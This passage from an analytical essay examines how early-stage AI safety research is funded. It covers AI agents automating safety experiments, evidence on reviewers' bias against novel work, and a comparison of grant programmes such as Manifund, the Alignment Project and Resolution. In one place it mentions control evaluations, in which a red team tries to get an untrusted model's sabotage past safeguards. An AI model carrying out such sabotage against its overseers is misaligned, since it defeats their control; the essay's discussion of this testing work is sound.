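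For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

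The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. But being able to make that many attempts is much of the benefit of automation. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

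The agents also did about equally well whether they started from a human idea or chose their own direction. But the directions they chose were narrow, so this is weak evidence that exploration no longer needs people. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the dominant literature.

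Scores on these problems rose while the variety of proposals stayed flat or fell slightly, so narrow search did no obvious harm. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could test only methods another model judged novel. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Removing the shared forum lowered the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, so sharing results seems to have helped more than any loss of diversity hurt, though this comparison used only one run with the forum and one without.

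In this work, as in Wen and colleagues' study, people had already decided what the problem was and how to measure progress. Chen and colleagues write that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. For known failures with fast tests, their results support the row of the table in which both trials and established work improve. They provide much less evidence about early-stage research, where finding a good measure is often the hard part.

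### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no such score, using the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables differs from the data a model was trained on. An agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission.

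They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early approaches. In the personas project, the agent also found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly, which bears on emergent misalignment.

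The agents failed mainly at deciding how long to pursue an idea. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Both began with their most ambitious hypotheses, dropped them after small, weak tests, and ended up with the least interesting ones. Each had used less than half of its running budget by the end. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

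Faster trials help little if a researcher overestimates their reliability and gives up on good ideas too quickly. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being good, and a small experiment would detect a good idea only 30% of the time. A negative result should lower the probability to about 15%, but an agent that treats the experiment as 90% reliable will lower it to 2.4%. In the first example, a lone team with no deadline should continue at 15% and stop at 2.4%.

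Two papers are a small sample, only one of them is close to AI safety, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures, so the failures don't seem specific to one company's system. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They stepped in only for practical matters such as software faults, deadlines and unreadable prose. Nobody tested having agents do the engineering while an experienced researcher decides which ideas deserve a second, larger experiment. The results suggest that this could work better than leaving the agents alone.

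Running many agents at once may add less than it seems to, because ten copies of one model that all make the same attempt are no more likely to succeed than one copy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes, and that training on human approval concentrates those mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. The paper does not test these claims experimentally, but the near-uniform proposals in Chen and colleagues' study fit its claim that agents' mistakes are correlated.

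Bowkis and colleagues also list steering research among the tasks that are hardest to check, because people can't reliably judge which directions are worth pursuing. Faster trials make that judgement harder. Under the deadline, with trials ten times as fast, the joint threshold is 0.65%, so whoever assigns the agents has to tell an idea with a 1 in 100 chance of working from one with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

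## Judging ideas before there are results

Even a funder with plenty of money and no interests of its own has to decide which ideas to pay for. Suppose one receives 200 proposals for $100,000 pilots. Ten are good and would each produce $1.5 million in benefits to society, and the other 190 are worthless. Funding everything would cost $20 million and produce $15 million in benefits. A reviewer who recommends 60% of the good proposals and 30% of the worthless ones would pick 63, including six good ones. Those pilots would cost $6.3 million and produce $9 million in benefits, although about nine in ten would fail.

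A reviewer who recommended just as many good ideas but only 10% of the bad ones would pick 25 proposals, and the net gain would rise from $2.7 million to $6.5 million. Reviewers can get closer to that accuracy when the applicant has a track record, the method is familiar, or a first experiment has worked. These signals are informative, so funders aren't wrong to use them, but a newcomer's rough idea has none of them. A funder with no prejudice against new ideas might still turn it down because it looks the same as the bad ones.

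### How reviewers treat novel work

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues turned a real grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. The reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

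Differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own, with the closest reviewers scoring a proposal about one point lower than the most distant. Proposals were assigned at random, so this was not because experts received worse proposals. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores, instead of by all reviewers' average, moved each one by about 32 places on average.

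To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian assign standard medical keywords to each proposal, then calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared in a published paper. Among otherwise similar proposals, the most novel scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth accounted for the penalty.

This second finding is much less secure than the first. Nobody can assign novelty at random, and the analysis used only 689 scores, from about 50 proposals with 14 reviewers each. The finding also depends on adjustments for topic, the author's publications, and details such as the number of references. Without these adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that lie outside what they know, but they had no measure of how good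 the proposals were. They accept that highly novel proposals might be worse on average.

How funders combine scores may also matter. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 9, 9, 3 and 3, and all four give another a 7. A funder that averages the scores will choose the second, although nobody is excited about it. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that averaging works against novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. When a large sample of biomedical researchers chose between projects for the study, they did not choose as the funding agencies do. However, Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about others, so it is unclear how often averaging puts novel proposals at a disadvantage.

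Novel work can also look unimpressive for years after publication. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. According to their VoxEU summary, 11% of more than a million articles from 2001 were novel. Over 14 years, the most novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field. Based on the first two years of citations alone, they were less likely to be in the top 1%, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. For moderately novel papers, the advantage took at least nine years to appear.

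A funder that judges research by two or three years of citations would therefore undervalue novel work. But novel work's advantage is small for any one paper, since 40% higher odds raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%. If safety research has only a few years to be useful, some of that advantage would also come too late. The response to emergent misalignment showed that recognition can come much faster in AI safety than it did in the journals of 2001. But it may still be slow for an idea that nobody can test quickly.

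Later work qualifies the claim that reviewers dislike novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and found no evidence of conservatism. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even among those with similarly enthusiastic reviews. One possible reason is that journals see finished work, after an unusual idea has produced a result that reviewers can examine. Researchers may never have written up the ideas that failed.

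Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined renewals of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. They used four measures of risk, including how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work and how much they stood out from their field. The NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates on all four measures, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Reviewers deciding on a renewal can see what the grant has produced, so finished results don't always protect risky work. Azoulay (2023) noted that researchers had yet to find out whether the same penalty applies to first applications, which are more like rough ideas.

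Small exploratory grants may not help much if the next funder judges applicants by their output. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that researchers use the R21, one of the NIH's smaller grants, to prepare an application for its standard grant. These researchers therefore have a strong incentive to publish quickly. An AI safety researcher who needs a larger grant after a six-month pilot has much the same incentive.

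### The streetlight argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that AI safety has come to favour problems where people can make visible progress over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

Wentworth's main explanation doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when humans can't check it. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance research. Bob works on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can see that he has produced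 something but can't easily tell whether it makes anyone safer.

Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and only people who get results stay for another year. If 10% of those on the hard problem and 70% of those on the easy one get results each year, five people are left on the hard problem after one year and 35 on the easy one. After two years, about 2% of the remaining researchers work on the hard problem, regardless of which problem matters more.

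Wentworth adds that people tend to turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and justify this afterwards. He also thinks AI companies prefer the safety theories that allow them to keep building. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can see ways to approach such problems, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

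The selection effect is plausible, and the NIH renewals suggest that something similar happens elsewhere in science. But as Wentworth says himself, it shows that a field would drift towards easy problems, not that those problems are the wrong ones. His conclusion that the field has gone wrong also depends on most current work doing little about the problems that matter. He mostly takes this as given and links to arguments for it elsewhere.

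His example also shows that neglecting early-stage research and favoring quick results are separate complaints, though people often confuse them. Bob's topic, debate, is itself still unproven, so a field could fund a lot of early-stage research while choosing only ideas that promise quick results.

One reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. A problem that is ten times as important but a hundred times as hard to advance is a worse use of a year's work. O'Brien and colleagues used the same logic in their survey, multiplying importance by tractability. But nobody knows how tractable an unexplored problem is, and exploratory research is often done to find out. Alice's failed attempt provided some evidence about tractability, but from only one person.

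Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth praised, also objected to dismissing the mainstream. He considers research on debate and other ways of delegating oversight vitally important, and he expects ordinary machine learning experiments to contribute to a proper theory of deep learning. He thinks demonstrations of dangerous behaviour probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay does, though they may be shallow science. He agrees that mathematical theory is neglected and possibly crucial, but thinks it could easily come too late or fail while more practical methods succeed.

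Gietelink Oldenziel defends alignment research against the claim that most of it is worthless. One can accept this defence and still favour moving some money towards theory, since an additional researcher can contribute more where few people work.

He also passed on a warning from another researcher, Adam Shai, that people easily fool themselves with philosophically beautiful ideas. Shai considered an experiment or a working model one of the main ways to find out whether they have. Suppose two people report a deep insight into how AI systems represent goals, and only one of them has understood anything. If neither can offer a test, a prediction or a proof, their essays will look similar to a funder, and a policy of backing hard problems regardless of output would fund both. Progress on such problems could be real before anyone can check it, but the funder would need some other way to recognize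 it.

### Legible and illegible problems

The streetlight argument is that easy problems attract people who could have worked on harder ones. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving the easy ones may even do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy the system anyway.

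If leaders delay deployment only until researchers solve the legible problems, solving those faster brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Suppose a legible problem will take six years to solve and an illegible one will take five. Leaders deploy after six years, when researchers have solved both. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in four years, leaders deploy a year before anyone has solved the illegible one.

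Now suppose competition would make companies deploy after four years regardless. The extra researchers would leave only the illegible problem open at that point, instead of both. In this case the same work reduces the danger, so Dai's conclusion depends heavily on whether leaders wait.

Commenters on Dai's post doubted that visible problems hold up deployment. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that people under the right incentives can fail to notice even obvious problems. A company might delay a release over one visible problem and accept another, in which case Dai's argument would apply only to the problems that do cause delays.

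Dai also reports a counterargument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve legible problems before they can make progress on less legible ones. For instance, aligning today's models with human feedback might build the knowledge and skills needed to supervise more capable systems. Dai wants to know how strong that dependence is, and whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

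Another commenter complained that Dai's post contained no examples. If important problems usually become obvious, having scarce researchers work on obscure ones would waste their time, and some topics may have few people working on them for good reason. Dai later published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible. He says some have become more legible over the years, while others remain obscure to many important groups.

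Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Dai's most useful suggestion for early-stage research. He thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and more urgent than working directly on legible or illegible problems. New framings can make a problem legible, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* did for deceptive alignment. Explaining a problem to leaders can also help even if they don't wait for every legible problem to be solved, as long as some of them respond to some problems. This does depend on researchers writing for outsiders.

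Dai expects problems that are illegible to leaders to be illegible to funders and researchers too. That would explain why work on them gets little money, but the illegibility also makes it hard for a funder to tell good work from bad.

### Is money or judgement scarcer?

If funders can't tell which rough ideas are good, more money may achieve little. People in AI safety have argued about this for years, and the answer has changed with how much money is available.

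In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that alignment grantmakers had for several years lacked projects they wanted to fund, but had recently begun to run out of money. His account came from casual conversations, in which he had heard that one grant round drew far more promising applications than it could fund and that the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make. Commenters blamed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose philanthropic money had brought many people into the field.

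Others pointed to a shortage of grantmakers instead. One commenter had asked staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to give the money out fast enough. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for funding, which funders do when money is short. Confusion about whether money was short was widespread. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, from August 2023, describes six months of asking people in the field whether to earn money for alignment research or work on it directly. None said money was a major constraint.

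When grantmakers are short of time, small projects can suffer most. According to a commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. The commenter thought it might be easier for a well-known organisation to get $1 million than for an individual to get $10,000. If every grant takes the same effort to assess, a grantmaker who can handle 50 a year will give away $65 million at Open Philanthropy's average and $1.9 million at the Long-Term Future Fund's. A funder trying to spend its money both well and quickly would then neglect cheap exploratory projects even if it thought highly of them.

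Since 2023, judgement has probably become scarcer relative to money. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter objected that five organisations could absorb another $10 million immediately. Both could be right, because funding an organisation with a known record takes much less judgement than finding an untried idea. The speaker in a 2025 Manifund talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, expected billions of dollars from Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety soon and said that the field lacked serious institutions to handle the money. Coefficient Giving's budget is also growing fast. However, most of these claims come from people who make grants or hire grantmakers, and nobody appears to have measured how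 much good work is waiting to be assessed.

Supervision is also scarce. In 2023, commenters said wealthy donors were approaching AI safety professors who had no good way to spend the money. One guessed that the professors already had as many students as they could mentor, since otherwise they would have admitted more. A newcomer with a grant but no mentor may take months to discover that an idea has already failed, and may not learn to tell a promising result from a misleading one.

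### The median researcher problem

More money can also change who applies. In the discussion of his 2023 post, Wentworth argued that technical fields have a "median researcher" problem, in which success depends on what typical researchers can recognise as good, even if the best researchers know better. The best psychology researchers understood enough statistics to spot bad studies, but typical ones did not, and studies that later failed to replicate became famous.

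Wentworth expects that if a government put $100 billion a year into alignment, many people would relabel their work as alignment research and soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would review one another's papers and proposals, so attention and then grants would go to work that met their standards, whether or not it was useful. Good researchers would have trouble finding one another, and newcomers would learn from the wrong people. Alignment has no test comparable to the clinical trials that show whether a cancer treatment works, so the field might never correct itself.

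In the example of the 200 proposals, this could happen without any change in the reviewer. Suppose news of the money attracts 400 more proposals, all of them bad. The reviewer still recommends six good ideas but now recommends 177 bad ones too. The pilots cost $18.3 million and return $9 million, so the programme loses $9.3 million instead of gaining $2.7 million. But if good and bad proposals had both tripled, the gain would have tripled too. The argument therefore depends on whether money attracts worse ideas than the field already has.

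Commenters gave reasons to doubt that Wentworth's argument always holds. One noted that machine learning still makes good progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money, perhaps because experiments give quick feedback and its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. Another pointed to French mathematics, where the state pays for many permanent positions and researchers have won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals. However, mathematicians can check a proof, while even a correct theorem about AI may be irrelevant to real systems. Wentworth's argument is strongest for research without such checks, which includes much early-stage work.

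Wentworth aimed this argument mainly at governments, because he thought private funders understood alignment well enough to choose better. One commenter who had talked with funders doubted this, and said that most of them judge by superficial signs. Wentworth also conceded that, leaving aside any boost to AI capabilities, a large amount of indiscriminate funding might still do some good. He was more confident that it would do less than a tenth of the good that simple multiplication suggests.

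### How much to spend and how to choose

Exploratory research may still be underfunded even if good judgement is scarce. In the example with 200 proposals, a funder that could afford only some of the 63 recommended pilots would get about $1.43 of benefit from each extra dollar, so it should have a larger budget. The other 137 proposals would cost $13.7 million and produce $6 million of benefit, so once the funder has paid for all 63 pilots, it should spend its next dollar on improving how it chooses proposals.

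Cutting the share of bad ideas that pass from 30% to 10% would be worth $3.8 million, or $19,000 for every proposal received. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, this would buy more than 120 hours of expert attention per proposal. Nobody knows whether closer reading would improve accuracy that much. Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the closest experts are better at separating the strongest proposals, but also harsher. A funder that uses such experts should correct for their harshness before comparing their scores with other reviewers' scores.

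If the streetlight argument is right, a funder that doubles its budget but still looks for quick output will mostly get more projects like Bob's. To fund more work like Alice's, it would have to judge some grants by different evidence, such as whether she can now explain why the obvious approaches fail. It could also pay reviewers to look for flaws in arguments that have no experimental support, and wait longer than two or three years before counting citations. Lotteries and regranting go further by making funding depend less on a panel agreeing about an idea in advance.

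## Grants for trying unproven ideas

Funders offer several kinds of grants for research that has no results yet. These grants differ in who decides, what applicants must show, how long they wait and how much they get. The differences matter because ideas go unfunded for different reasons. A student may need $500 for computing time, which is too small a grant for a large foundation to process. A mathematician with an unusual theory may need a salary for several years without having to show early results.

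### Small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. EA Funds is now closing it and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff and takes applications at any time from individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with a new project. It expects to make few grants above $300,000. It starts with about $1 million, enough for two dozen grants of the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise more.

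EA Funds thinks that small grants affect how many people attempt something new. Someone with a safe job has to weigh keeping it against months of uncertain fundraising, and whether a pilot happens often depends on a first $25,000. Many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds also prefers open applications to commissioning work, because it expects some of its best grants to fund projects it wouldn't have thought to commission.

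Carefully assessing an application for a small grant can cost more than the grant itself. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, reports in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that it made 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for computing time. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, five hours of expert review would cost $750. A funder can skip much of the checking if it already knows the applicants, and most of BlueDot's grants went to people who had taken or helped to teach its courses.

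The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, offer money, computing power and office space. The current call closes on 31 October 2026. Staff read the proposals first and send strong ones to technical advisers. The institute wants high-risk projects with a large potential benefit, but it also favours proven teams with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. It gives priority to people who will work at a hub in person and use AI as their main tool. These terms suit someone who can build a prototype quickly better than someone still working out how to state a problem.

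Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers credits instead of cash to people doing safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The credits are for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested topic builds on emergent misalignment. Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary and their CVs (*Safety Research Grants*). The company judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, whether the measurements capture what they claim to, and how easily other people could use the method. Because the credits can't cover living expenses, they mainly help people who already have an income and an idea they can test.

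Some of the best evidence for small early grants comes from energy technology. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) studied a US Department of Energy programme for small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, which let her compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19% and increased patenting and revenue. The programme's second grants, of about $1 million, did much less. Howell concluded that the first grants helped because they paid for prototypes, not because winning impressed investors.

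Safety research lacks venture capitalists who will pay for the next step once a prototype works, so an early grant might lead to less than it would for a company. However, Howell found that grants had larger effects on companies that had more trouble raising money, and researchers with rough ideas also struggle to get funding.

### Regranting

Regranting gives individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. Manifund publishes everything on its platform, and its regrantors sometimes decide within days, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. Manifund moved about $6 million in 2025 and about $3 million in the first half of 2026.

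A proposal that divides opinion is more likely to be funded when one supporter is enough than when reviewers' scores are averaged. The disadvantage is that a bad proposal can also be funded if just one person misjudges it.

The 200 proposals from the earlier example, of which ten are good, show when regranting works. Suppose three people judge each proposal independently. The table gives the programme's net benefit under two rules:

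| Share of ideas each person would back | Any one of the three can fund | Two of the three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of good ideas, 30% of worthless ones | $0.6 million | $5.0 million |
| 60% of good ideas, 5% of worthless ones | $10.4 million | $8.9 million |

In the first row, letting any one judge fund a project means paying for about two-thirds of the worthless proposals. Requiring two judges to agree filters most of them out. In the second row, the judges are rarely fooled, so requiring agreement mainly keeps good ideas from being funded. At least one judge backs 94% of the good ideas, but two or more back only 65%.

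Regranting therefore works best when regrantors stay within subjects they know well. Staying within those subjects may also lead them to fund people they know, which wouldn't help newcomers without connections. Outsiders can look for this pattern in Manifund's public records, though the records can't show which proposals a regrantor never heard about.

### Open calls

An open call lets people the funder doesn't already know apply for grants. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. The funder encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure about accepting a grant, partly to find out how much demand there was.

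Submitting a rough idea took little effort, but the choice of topics favoured more developed ones. Open Philanthropy (2025) marked eight of its 21 research areas as favourites. One was control evaluations, in which one team designs safeguards for using an untrusted model and another team tries to get sabotage past them. Researchers had already agreed on much of this method, and Open Philanthropy's detailed guide required proposals in this area to include realistic tasks, a set of safeguards and a strong attacking team.

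The funder set a high bar for proposals on more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants who had a choice to avoid these areas. But it also thought that quite possibly none of the approaches under discussion would work for superintelligent systems, which is a strong reason to look for new ones.

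A high bar for moonshot proposals can still make sense if most are poor or nobody on the staff can judge them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. Its favourites included some unproven work, such as estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The call was therefore fairly open to new methods, but less open to new framings.

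When the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it chose research areas that it thought the field underrated and arranged them as questions for particular disciplines. An economist or a complexity theorist could see where their skills might help without first learning the field's vocabulary. Researchers could also propose work outside these areas.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, and 60 received grants, an acceptance rate of about 7.5%. The £27 million available comes to about £450,000 per project.

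The UK AI Security Institute had little time to choose a shortlist. According to its *How to apply* (2025), applications closed on 10 September, and it planned to announce the shortlist a week later. Ten people reading for that whole working week could have given each application about half an hour. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from one of the project's research sponsors, which gave researchers with good ideas but weak plans a chance to fix the plans. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions.

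The institute wanted proposals to go beyond incremental improvements, but it also asked for clear objectives and methods, tangible outputs, and a team with a track record. A project without a settled research question would have trouble meeting those conditions. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. This is awkward for a researcher who has no savings or who discovers in the second month that the original question was wrong.

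The three projects the institute chose to highlight are exploratory, but their leaders are well established. These few selected examples aren't enough to tell how newcomers did overall. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The third grant went to LawZero, founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for a system trained to have as little agency as possible.

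In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without explaining the change, that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. Rejected applicants who hoped to revise and resubmit their proposals will have to seek funding elsewhere.

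### Incubators and large institutes

Some researchers need colleagues more than money. FAR.AI began in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research and planned to turn small research efforts into large ones. Its founders saw many people working on a few agendas, mainly RLHF and interpretability, and a long tail of other agendas pursued by single researchers or teams of two or three. They thought many good ideas in that tail were stuck for lack of institutional support.

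FAR.AI set out to build a shared team of engineers, junior researchers and writers who would work with outside research leads. If an idea did well, it would get more people. This approach bases the decision to expand on early results instead of a proposal, and it helps theorists who have no engineer to build a prototype.

FAR.AI now looks more like an ordinary research institute. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, working on subjects such as robustness, deception and formal arguments that a system is safe, and to add a governance team and fellowships for at least 20 people a year. FAR.AI still describes its research as a portfolio of agendas, but it no longer gives supporting outsiders' agendas as its main purpose. It has not published figures on how many outside ideas it took on or how many of them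 grew, so its early years provide little evidence about whether incubation works.

Resolution pursues many uncertain ideas within one organisation. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed debate. In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted it $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant ever. The grant is more than four times the total the Long-Term Future Fund has given since 2017.

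Resolution plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment, including debate, theories of how neural networks learn, and the mathematics of games between agents. Any of them could fail, but Resolution expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, even if honest play is the best strategy in debate, debate is useless if training never reaches it. A theory of learning might show whether training would. If separate organisations shared ideas only every six months, there might be few such exchanges before superintelligence arrives.

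Putting teams in one organisation can also reduce free-riding. If their directors cared about the whole organisation's results and not just their own area's, the teams could keep testing an uncertain idea past the point where a lone team would give up, as in Keller and colleagues' model.

But Zollman's simulations suggest that bringing everyone together could also make researchers more likely to abandon a good idea after a few bad early results. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial autonomy over research, hiring and culture, which may reduce this risk. They will all still report to Irving, and all their funding will initially come from one source.

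A large institute also competes for scarce people. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and doesn't plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentorship. It acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. It also acknowledges that new ideas become more valuable if AI can automate much of the testing. The grant includes a small budget for regranting to outsiders, and Resolution says it will encourage funders to support smaller organisations.

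Funding the same amount of research through open calls would require judging far more proposals. $160 million would pay for about 265 projects at the Alignment Project's average grant size and the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. Reviewers would have to read about 3,500 applications to select that many at the Alignment Project's acceptance rate. Coefficient Giving instead made one decision and left the rest to Irving and his directors. This saves the funder's time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on how much more it can do, but it puts the whole sum at risk if the funder has misjudged the people in charge.

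### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Who decides | Evidence required | Time to decision | Typical size | Main obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Fund staff | An application at any time | No target yet | Below $150,000 | Large funders skip small projects |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors | Whatever convinces one of them | As little as days | About $26,000 | Panels disagree about unusual ideas |
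| Foresight's nodes | Staff and advisers | Milestones and a capable team | About three months | $30,000 to $100,000 | Researchers lack computing power and peers |
| Thinking Machines' credits | The company | One page and CVs | A week after the deadline | Up to $50,000 in credits | Experiments cost too much |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Its staff | 300 words, then a full proposal | About two months | $50,000 to $5 million | Those who benefit don't pay |
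| Alignment Project | Staff, reviewers and a board | A short proposal, then a full one | Eight to ten weeks planned | £50,000 to £1 million | Other disciplines don't know the problems |
| FAR.AI's early incubation | FAR.AI | Progress with borrowed staff | No published figure | Staff time | Theorists lack engineers |
| Resolution's grant | Coefficient Giving, then research directors | The founders' plan | Six weeks | $160 million | Separate teams free-ride on one another |

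Funders sometimes approve large grants faster than small ones. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, while someone asking Foresight for $30,000 should expect to wait three months. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

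In the earlier example with a random deadline, a three-month wait would reduce a project's expected value by about 7%. The greater risk may be that the applicant takes another job. But faster decisions help only people who get as far as a conversation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new safety organisations, tries to reach more potential founders through talent scouts, pitch days, and a bounty for successful referrals.

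### Funding people for longer

Most of these grants pay for a particular project. The alternative is to fund a promising person and accept that some of what they try will fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied this approach among biologists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The institute supports investigators for five years at a time, lets them change direction, treats the first renewal leniently, and phases out its funding if it does not renew the appointment. Most of their peers relied on NIH grants, which were usually shorter and tied to specific projects.

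"Incentives and Creativity" compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose earlier records most resembled the investigators'. The appointments increased the number of papers an investigator published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. An increase in both successes and failures is what one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

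The charity did not choose its investigators at random, so it may have spotted talent that their earlier records didn't show. The appointments also brought money and prestige, and the study cannot fully separate their effects from those of the freedom to fail. Five years may also be too long to wait in safety research. A funder could still apply the principle to a one-year grant by paying in advance and basing renewal on what the researcher learned, including from ideas that did not work.

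### Lotteries

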